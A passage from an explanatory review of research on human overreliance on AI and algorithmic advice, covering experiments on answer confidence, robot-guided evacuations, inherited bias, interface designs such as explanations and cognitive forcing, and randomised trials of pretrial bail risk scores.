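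The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People had to request the AI's answer in the second and third experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fourth.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
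|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

These experiments measure a shift in whether people answer at all, and the fourth shows its size most clearly. For every 100 questions, unpaid participants without AI declined to answer 35, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. With the AI's answer on screen, they declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. On net, 34 of the 54 additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer. At work, those 34 could matter more than one would expect from their number, because an employee who admits to not knowing may look the answer up or ask a colleague.

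Access to the AI also made people much more confident. Participants in the second experiment rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 29.6 among people working alone and 75.9 among those with access to the AI. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Paid participants who worked alone were right 33 percent of the time, which was close to their average confidence, while those with the AI were right 17 percent of the time, far below theirs.

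This overconfidence may help explain why so few people declined. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent, so someone who is 73.5 percent sure should answer, and would make money if that confidence were justified. In the fourth experiment, paid participants lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question with the AI's advice and 0.7 cents without it.

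Payment raised accuracy with AI by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments, but raised accuracy without AI only in the second. Paid participants also requested the AI's advice less often, 4.93 times instead of 5.44 in the second experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. Even when paid, people with AI remained far less accurate than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that AI access would weaken this effect. In the third and fourth experiments, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, people with AI declined about 6 points more often when they were paid. The researchers found no sign that AI access weakened the effect of payment.

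The exact figures depend partly on the method. People working alone declined to answer less often in the second experiment than in the others, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. The marking may also have favoured people without AI, because "a car" counted as acceptable for the question about the film character's vehicle. Someone guessing alone could easily type that, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" would presumably have been marked wrong. This could explain part of the accuracy gap on that question, but not the drop in "I don't know" answers.

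### What deliberately misleading questions can show

The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who has often got correct answers from chatbots has reason to expect a correct one about a football shirt, and the experiments gave no feedback to suggest otherwise. Relying on the advice may therefore have been sensible, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. The results do show that people accept wrong answers they can't easily check.

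Nor do they show whether AI advice makes people less accurate overall. In the fourth experiment, wrong advice lowered unpaid participants' accuracy from 27 percent to 7 percent, a loss of 20 points. Suppose right advice would have raised it to 90 percent, a gain of 63 points. An AI that is right on a share p of the questions breaks even when

63 × p = 20 × (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.24, so an AI that was right on even a third of such questions would make people more accurate on average. Better models already exceed that rate. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the vehicle question but were often right on the others.

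The calculation assumes people would treat wrong answers from a better AI the same way, which may not be true. They might trust it more and check it less, so each remaining error would do more damage. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much if the advice were usually right.

### Following a robot toward the fire

In a virtual-reality study at the University of California, Merced, about 300 students followed a robot guide through a building, according to a Korean news article (Hong, 2026, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*). The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting began, and the robot told the students to follow it. Fifty-nine percent did, passing safe exits or hiding places on their way toward the flames or gunfire.

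The researchers tried to make the danger convincing. During the fire, a device worn around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. During the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass.

In a test without guidance, the robot switched itself off at the start of the emergency, and every student escaped or hid, according to Hong. The students could therefore recognise the danger and find safety by themselves, so the full 59 percent appears to be an effect of the robot's instructions.

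Students followed a humanoid robot more often (69 percent) than a less human-looking one (49 percent). If the researchers divided the 300 students evenly between these two robots and the switched-off condition, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. The robot's appearance probably mattered, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

The students may have thought that obeying the robot was part of the exercise. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tried to prevent this in an earlier version of the shooting scenario, described in their 2023 workshop paper *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. In the first building, which was peaceful, the robot told participants that they could go anywhere, gave them two minutes to explore and then asked them to lead the way out through any exit they liked. It also told them that they could use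 any visible exit at any time, so they are unlikely to have felt trapped. Some may still have followed the robot out of curiosity, or because they knew that no experiment would really hurt them.

Experiments in real buildings give some evidence that results from virtual evacuations carry over. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), which used artificial smoke and fire alarms, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a fire-alarm experiment in a physical building with a virtual copy and found that people chose similar exits in both. However, people in a physical building may also suspect that an emergency is staged.

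A stronger test of whether mistakes make people less willing to follow a robot would include a robot that made none. In Holbrook and colleagues' design, every participant sees the robot make two mistakes. If the Merced study did the same, its 59 percent result shows that many people follow a robot after seeing it fail, but it doesn't measure how many more would have followed one that made no mistakes.

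Emergencies leave little time to think, but the same laboratory also found strong effects in a task where people made a first judgement before hearing the robot's. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a difficult simulation. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. People still reversed their decisions in most of these cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. By comparison, people in the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed gave up a right answer for wrong advice only about a fifth of the time. The difficulty of the images may explain some of the difference, since a person who is nearly guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer.

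### Errors that all point the same way

Random errors partly cancel out over many decisions, but a biased program's errors do not. Suppose a sales manager gives a program's forecasts a weight of 0.4. If the program is 10 units too high half the time and 10 units too low the other half, its errors move the manager's forecasts up or down by 4 units, which averages out to zero. If it is always 10 units too low for one region, the manager's forecasts for that region are 4 units lower every time. Asking more managers won't remove this error if they all use the same program.

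Biased AI recommendations can change who gets a job interview. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations, with or without help from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés, and participants could infer whether candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian from their names and memberships of affinity groups. Participants selected candidates of each race at equal rates when they worked without AI or with an AI that had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

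The comparison with unaided decisions is important here because no single choice need look like a mistake. Suppose a recruiter decides between two equally good candidates, one white and one Black, for each of 100 jobs. Alone, the recruiter picks 50 of each. With a biased program, the recruiter picks 70 white candidates and 30 Black ones. Each decision is defensible, so there are no wrong answers to count, and the program's influence shows up only in the totals. (This is a different problem from people following the same recommendation more for one race than for another, which can happen with risk scores in courts.)

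The 90 percent is the highest figure Wilson and colleagues report, so it doesn't represent the typical effect. The candidates were also equally qualified, so a participant with no reason to prefer either could use the AI to break the tie. A biased recommendation might have less effect where one candidate is clearly better. But employers often have to choose among similar applicants, and Wilson and colleagues found that the AI's bias could affect decisions even when people thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

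Telling people that an AI is biased doesn't always reduce its influence. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a study in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their opinions moved toward the AI's position. Telling some of them about the bias beforehand didn't reduce the effect, and neither did telling people afterwards.

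By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings did reduce how much of an AI's bias people picked up. The results may differ because its participants were classifying images, so people alert to mistakes could check the AI's answer against the picture, which they couldn't do with an opinion about the death penalty.

### Errors that outlast the machine

A biased AI may continue to influence people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, either alone or with help from a biased AI. Those who had help reproduced the AI's errors and kept making them when they later worked without it.

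This is surprising because the task was easy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* explains that the images had clear classification criteria, people could apply them well without help, and the AI's errors were noticeable. Participants may have treated the AI's answers as worked examples and learned a slightly wrong rule, which they then applied by themselves. If they had merely deferred to the AI, they should have stopped making its errors as soon as it was gone.

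The experiments don't show that experienced professionals would respond in the same way. Someone who has classified images for ten years has many earlier examples to weigh against the AI's, and may eventually find out at work which answers were wrong. Yet a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which the same paper cites, reported that clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The effect doesn't seem limited to medical images either. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found across several kinds of task that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves.

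Lasting effects like these also make a biased program's influence harder to measure. Suppose handlers refuse 10 percent of claims from one district before an insurer introduces a biased program, and 18 percent while they use it. When the insurer switches it off for a month, they still refuse 15 percent. If the insurer uses that month as the baseline, the program appears to have added 3 percentage points to the refusal rate, when it added 8 to the original rate if nothing else has changed.

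## Which design choices change how far people follow?

A company may need months to correct a biased or unreliable program, but it can change how the program presents its answers much sooner. A new design might make people follow recommendations more often, whether right or wrong, or it might help them tell right advice from wrong. Their decisions can become more accurate either way, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which has happened.

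Suppose a program classifies insurance claims as genuine or fraudulent and is right on 75 percent of them. A handler who makes the final decision then has an accuracy of

0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice rejected

Suppose 75% of the recommendations are right and 25% are wrong. If a redesigned screen makes the handler follow all of them 10 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points, although the handler is no better at spotting errors. Conversely, a design that makes people more sceptical can lower accuracy even if they get better at spotting errors. Because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, accuracy falls unless the handler's rate of following wrong advice drops by at least three points for each point it drops for right advice.

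### Explanations

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether explanations help people catch an AI model's mistakes. The 240 participants, who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, each looked at 16 online listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed every car from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the answer based on both, which was right 75 percent of the time. Some groups also saw the separate answers based on photographs alone and specifications alone, a short written explanation, or all of these.

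| Shown with the combined answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.8% |
| Separate answers | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 63.9% |
| Separate answers and explanations | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points for people who saw only the combined answer and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate ones. But they didn't measurably help people catch errors. People followed right advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without, and rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without. So accuracy rose because people more often followed a program that was usually right. Even the best group scored below the 75 percent it would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in how often people caught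 errors.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't change. In a study with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted important features, gave similar examples, or did both. None improved reliance compared with plain advice. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

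### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. Suppose a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the program draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. This works better when the program says a route exists than when it says none does, because one blocked route doesn't rule out others. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's judgment of whether a hotel review is fake doesn't allow this kind of check, because the reader still doesn't know whether those words are signs of a fake.

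Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld were sorting published studies, so they could have known the results when they decided which explanations counted as checkable.

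*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a larger benefit. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right on six of them.

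| Shown to participants | Right advice followed | AI's errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with AI-written explanations followed more of the AI's correct advice and also corrected more of its errors, so they weren't just trusting it more. They were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. Each group had only 20 people, but the differences in accuracy were too large to explain by chance.

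AI-written explanations had no comparable effect on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw them followed 84.2 percent of the right advice but corrected only 16.2 percent of the errors. That was the lowest correction rate for any format, though the differences between formats could be due to chance. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but find it harder to compare a fluent description of shapes with the picture. That would fit Fok and Weld's theory, but they list written reasons for logic questions among the things people can't use to check an answer. If it's that hard to tell in advance whether an explanation will help people check an answer, designers will have to test each kind.

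### Stated accuracy and confidence

A program can display its overall accuracy or its confidence in each answer. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it may change how much people follow the program's answers but can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. People may also not make full use of it. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people learned that the AI had been about 76 percent accurate. They solved 37.0 percent of the visual puzzles alone and 49.8 percent after seeing its answers. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

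Showing the AI's confidence in each answer is more promising because confidence varies from case to case. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. People struggled with the same cases as the AI. Suppose a program is right on 60 percent of the 20 claims it marks as uncertain. A handler who decides those claims alone gets four more right than the program at 80 percent accuracy, but one fewer at 55 percent.

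According to the same paper, hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but did not make them more accurate.

Part of the difficulty is in using the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues showed one group the AI's probability for every possible answer to the visual puzzles, and that group scored 60.5 percent. A simple rule applied to the same people's answers would have scored 69.5 percent. The rule was to accept the AI's answer if its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise keep the person's answer. The researchers worked out the rule afterwards, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

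Practice can help people judge when to follow an AI. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people repeatedly predicted whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when its stated confidence was higher. A lender who waits three years to see whether a loan goes bad would have far less chance to learn this.

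### Judging first, waiting and asking

Designers can also require some effort from people before showing them the AI's answer, using features called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to safety measures such as checklists in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice and tested three versions. People either made their own decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

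The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Comparison groups either saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced effort |
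|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When people were forced to make an effort, they followed wrong advice 16 percentage points less often, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. They must therefore have followed right advice less often too, and the averages imply a drop from about 72 percent to 67 percent. People got better at telling right advice from wrong, but this didn't raise accuracy because right advice was three times as common. When the AI was wrong, people who had to make an effort still did much worse than people who had no AI.

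The three versions didn't differ measurably, so asking for a judgement first worked about as well as a 30-second wait. Judging first doesn't always reduce following, though. In the re-arrest experiment, people who judged first ended up closer to the tool's estimates than people who saw it from the start. Results from later tests of forced effort have also been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

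### The work of rejecting a suggestion

Effort has the opposite effect when it comes after the answer and is required only of people who disagree. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had written them. Everyone marked each figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type in the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

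People with this extra work rejected fewer figures, whether the figures were wrong or right. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and time on the task. The typing therefore made people follow the program more often without making them better reviewers. If an employer requires a written reason for overruling a program but not for accepting its answer, employees will probably accept more of its answers too.

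Beck and colleagues expected first impressions to matter, but whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Attitudes to AI did make a difference. Among the many participants who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. The investors studied by Musso and Kappes, by contrast, took AI advice about equally whatever they thought of AI. Beck and colleagues' participants could check their answers against a table, so sceptics may have checked more.

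### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. Some participants also saw another online worker's answer. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer, but they also followed right advice less often, and their accuracy didn't measurably change. They also took longer and were more confident in their correct decisions.

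A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from another person or another AI. But second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right, so a third experiment, with 336 people, let participants choose whether to ask for one. Those who asked followed wrong advice less often without ignoring right advice more often, but only when the second source usually agreed with the AI. Because they chose to ask, they may already have been more careful than those who didn't.

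Agreement between answers can also mislead people. In the used-car experiment, the AI's separate answers from photographs and specifications worked rather like two extra opinions. When the two agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the two disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Yet the AI's combined answer was right 75 percent of the time whether or not they agreed, and all the answers came from the same model.

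### Permission to adjust

People who distrust a program may be more willing to use it if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. People chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast better as a result.

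*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 180 people. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions within limits, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent of those who couldn't. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect; 63.9 percent chose to use the model when it was transparent and 60.2 percent when it was opaque.

These percentages count people who adopt the model, and some of them will then move its forecasts back toward their own. If people who turn the model down give it a weight of 0, the fixed version has an average weight of 0.51. The adjustable version has more influence only if its users give it an average weight above about 0.69 (0.511/0.739), which is likely when the limits on adjustment are tight. Permission to adjust doesn't help people know when an adjustment is needed. It helps mostly by getting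 people to use a model that forecasts better than they do, so it could do harm if the model forecasts worse than they do.

### Machines that abstain

Designers can program an AI to withhold advice when its confidence is low. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they still get. They gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, while the other always got advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

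| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among non-experts could be due to chance. Among experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Experts who always got advice accepted 56.7 percent of it in these cases early on and 41.4 percent later, while those with the abstaining AI showed no such fall.

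Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because experts found it less tiring to work with an AI that sometimes gave no advice. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort explains only 2.3 points of the 15-point difference. The comparison also involved more than the amount of advice. On two decisions, the AI that always advised recommended an equally good alternative, so it contradicted people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, though with so few experts they could have missed an effect.

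All the advice in this experiment was right, and the researchers withheld it at random. The results therefore show a change in people's willingness to follow advice, but not whether they became better at rejecting wrong advice. A system that withheld its least reliable answers would have a further advantage, because people would see fewer wrong answers they might follow.

However, people can make worse decisions in the cases where the AI gives no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a medical study, abstention offset some of the harm from inaccurate AI, but clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed more cases. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. Telling people what the AI would have predicted may not help, because *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) suggests that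 sharing its predictions in ambiguous cases can make decisions worse.

### Stakes, difficulty and self-confidence

Raising the stakes doesn't reliably make people use advice better. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, money made people more likely to override wrong answers about films, but a bonus for the most accurate 10 percent had no effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 302 people 50 cents for each hotel review they classified correctly and, in some rounds, took away 80 cents for each mistake. With this penalty, people who saw either no explanation or one written by ChatGPT gave up slightly more of their own right answers, which the study measured as lower relative self-reliance.

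In other rounds, people earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. Under this time limit, the group with ChatGPT's explanations did worse on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They may have needed more time to check the explanations. A design that works in an experiment without time pressure could therefore fail in a busy office.

People catch fewer errors when the errors are harder to understand. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits, but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions to count. Slowing reviewers down might help them catch mistyped digits, but they probably need training to catch errors in applying the rules.

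Self-confidence affects how far people follow AI advice, regardless of the design. In the visual puzzles, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 percent. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but He and colleagues warn that overestimating one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance. In the abstention experiment, people's response to the AI depended on how expert they thought they were, not on how accurate they were without it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* cites evidence that correcting people's self-confidence can improve reliance but isn't enough by itself.

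A company can't safely copy a design just because it worked elsewhere. People who saw the AI's probabilities had the highest average score of any group on the visual puzzles and the lowest on the logic questions. The two tasks used different AI models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

The effect of a design choice on people's accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right, even if people respond in the same way. Showing the separate used-car answers made people follow right advice 4.9 points more often and wrong advice 6.1 points more often. Because the AI was right 75 percent of the time, people's accuracy rose by about 2 points. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same response would have lowered their accuracy by 0.6 points.

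## What happens in courts, public agencies and firms?

Most people in these experiments judged hotel reviews, used cars or films for a small payment, and their mistakes harmed no one, whereas a bail judge's mistake can keep someone in jail for weeks. Judges may follow a recommendation less than online workers do, because they have years of experience and information about the case that the program lacks. Or they may follow it more, because it can help them defend their decision if a released defendant commits a crime.

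### Two trials of the same bail score

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money (cash bail). Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

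The first randomised trial of the score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and the data so far cover 1,891 defendants. Court employees calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only in even-numbered cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judges' decisions with the formula's recommendations, including those the judges never saw.

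*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the same score, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first decision from the files, without a hearing, and the researchers randomly chose which defendants judges would receive the score for.

These are the shares of defendants who had to post cash bail, calculated from the two papers' figures:

| Formula's recommendation | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
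|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

The Wisconsin judges became more lenient when the formula recommended release and stricter when it recommended bail. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so the bottom row makes it look as if the judges ignored the score. Their decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5 percent when they could. That rise of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

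In Utah, showing the score increased agreement by about the same amount, from 42 to 48 percent, but nearly all of the shift there was toward leniency. Judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they couldn't see the score and 23.6 percent when they could, a difference of roughly 250 people.

The difference probably has a lot to do with how often the judges already imposed bail. The Wisconsin formula recommended bail in 36 percent of cases, more often than the judges imposed it. The Utah judges imposed bail in 82 percent of cases without the score, while the formula recommended it in only about 35 percent. When the Utah judges disagreed with the formula, it was therefore usually because they would have been harsher, so following it more often meant releasing more people. A court that wants to know whether a score will make its judges stricter or more lenient should first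 compare the score's recommendations with the decisions the judges already make.

The effects on particular groups are less certain. In Wisconsin, judges released 79 percent of women without cash bail when the score was hidden and 84 percent when it was shown. But the trial included only 400 women, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

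In either trial, seeing the score in one case could have affected a judge's decision in the next, but the Wisconsin researchers found evidence against this.

### Only released defendants can reoffend

To find out whether the score improved decisions, researchers have to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can release someone who then commits a crime, or impose bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show only the first kind. They don't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and even a defendant who pays bail and leaves might have behaved differently if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Lenders have the same problem, since they learn about repayment only from people they lent money to.

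If defendants who had to post bail had been released instead, they might not have behaved like released defendants with similar scores. In Utah, among defendants for whom the formula recommended release but the judge couldn't see the recommendation, 9.8 percent of those released were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those who had to post bail. Bail may sometimes make people more likely to offend, for instance by putting them under financial strain. But judges had also read a police officer's account of each arrest, and they had probably picked out some of the riskier people.

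Random assignment solves part of the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can measure the change in the number of mistakes without ever measuring the number itself. Here are the Wisconsin results for new crimes, converted to 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Released, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

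Of every 1,000 defendants, judges without the score released without bail 524 people who committed no new crime, and judges with the score released 531. Nobody knows how many defendants in total would commit no new crime if released without bail, but because the researchers assigned cases at random, that number should be about the same in both groups. Judges with the score therefore imposed unnecessary bail on about 7 fewer people per 1,000. They also released 11 fewer people who went on to commit a crime.

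Both changes are improvements, but together they reduce the error rate by less than 2 percentage points, and I roughly estimate the margin of error at 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore report no significant gain in accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes from this result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. I am more cautious, because a trial of this size could have missed an improvement of several points.

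None of the cases in the trial were decided by the formula alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. For missed court dates and violent crimes, the range still showed that the formula would have made more mistakes than the judges. In particular, it tended to recommend bail for people who didn't need it.

Other researchers have worked without a trial. *Man and machine* reports that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used cases that courts had assigned at random to judges who differed in leniency. Some of the defendants released by a lenient judge therefore resemble those jailed by a strict one, and the released defendants' behaviour gives some indication of what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This comparison isn't possible for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the researchers simulated several possibilities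 for them.

### A recommendation that added no information

A risk score can change how risky a judge thinks a defendant is, but a recommendation can also change the consequences the judge expects to face personally. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates these effects using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a program rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for defendants with low or moderate ratings. The program still calculated risk the same way.

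Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, for whom the recommendation didn't change. It rose for every score in the low and moderate range.

Albright also looked at defendants near the cut-off. The program rated a score of 13 as moderate and 14 as high, so two people on either side of the line were nearly alike but only one came with a lenient recommendation. They weren't quite alike in other ways, though. The one with 14 also carried a "high" label and was more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright measured the gap at the cut-off in both periods:

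- Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail.
- After the law, they were 12.7 points more likely to avoid it.

The estimated effect of the recommendation is an increase of 6.2 points, which is large given that only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail. But the 6.5-point figure is imprecise because there were only about two months of data from before the law.

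The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had apparently been ignoring. Part of the change could therefore have come from these judges starting to read the ratings in June 2011, rather than from the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases before the law, and that after adjusting for this, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30 to 40 percent.

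The most convincing evidence comes from defendants any judge would recognise as low-risk, those charged with a misdemeanour who had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from a program's rating, yet lenient decisions for this group also increased by about 15 points. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. I find this plausible, but the figures would look much the same if judges had read the new law as an instruction to be more lenient.

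Whichever explanation is right, these judges weren't following the recommendation because they thought it was more accurate than their own judgment. An experiment on crowd workers would miss this effect almost entirely, because participants risk only a few cents when they depart from the advice.

### Sentencing in Virginia

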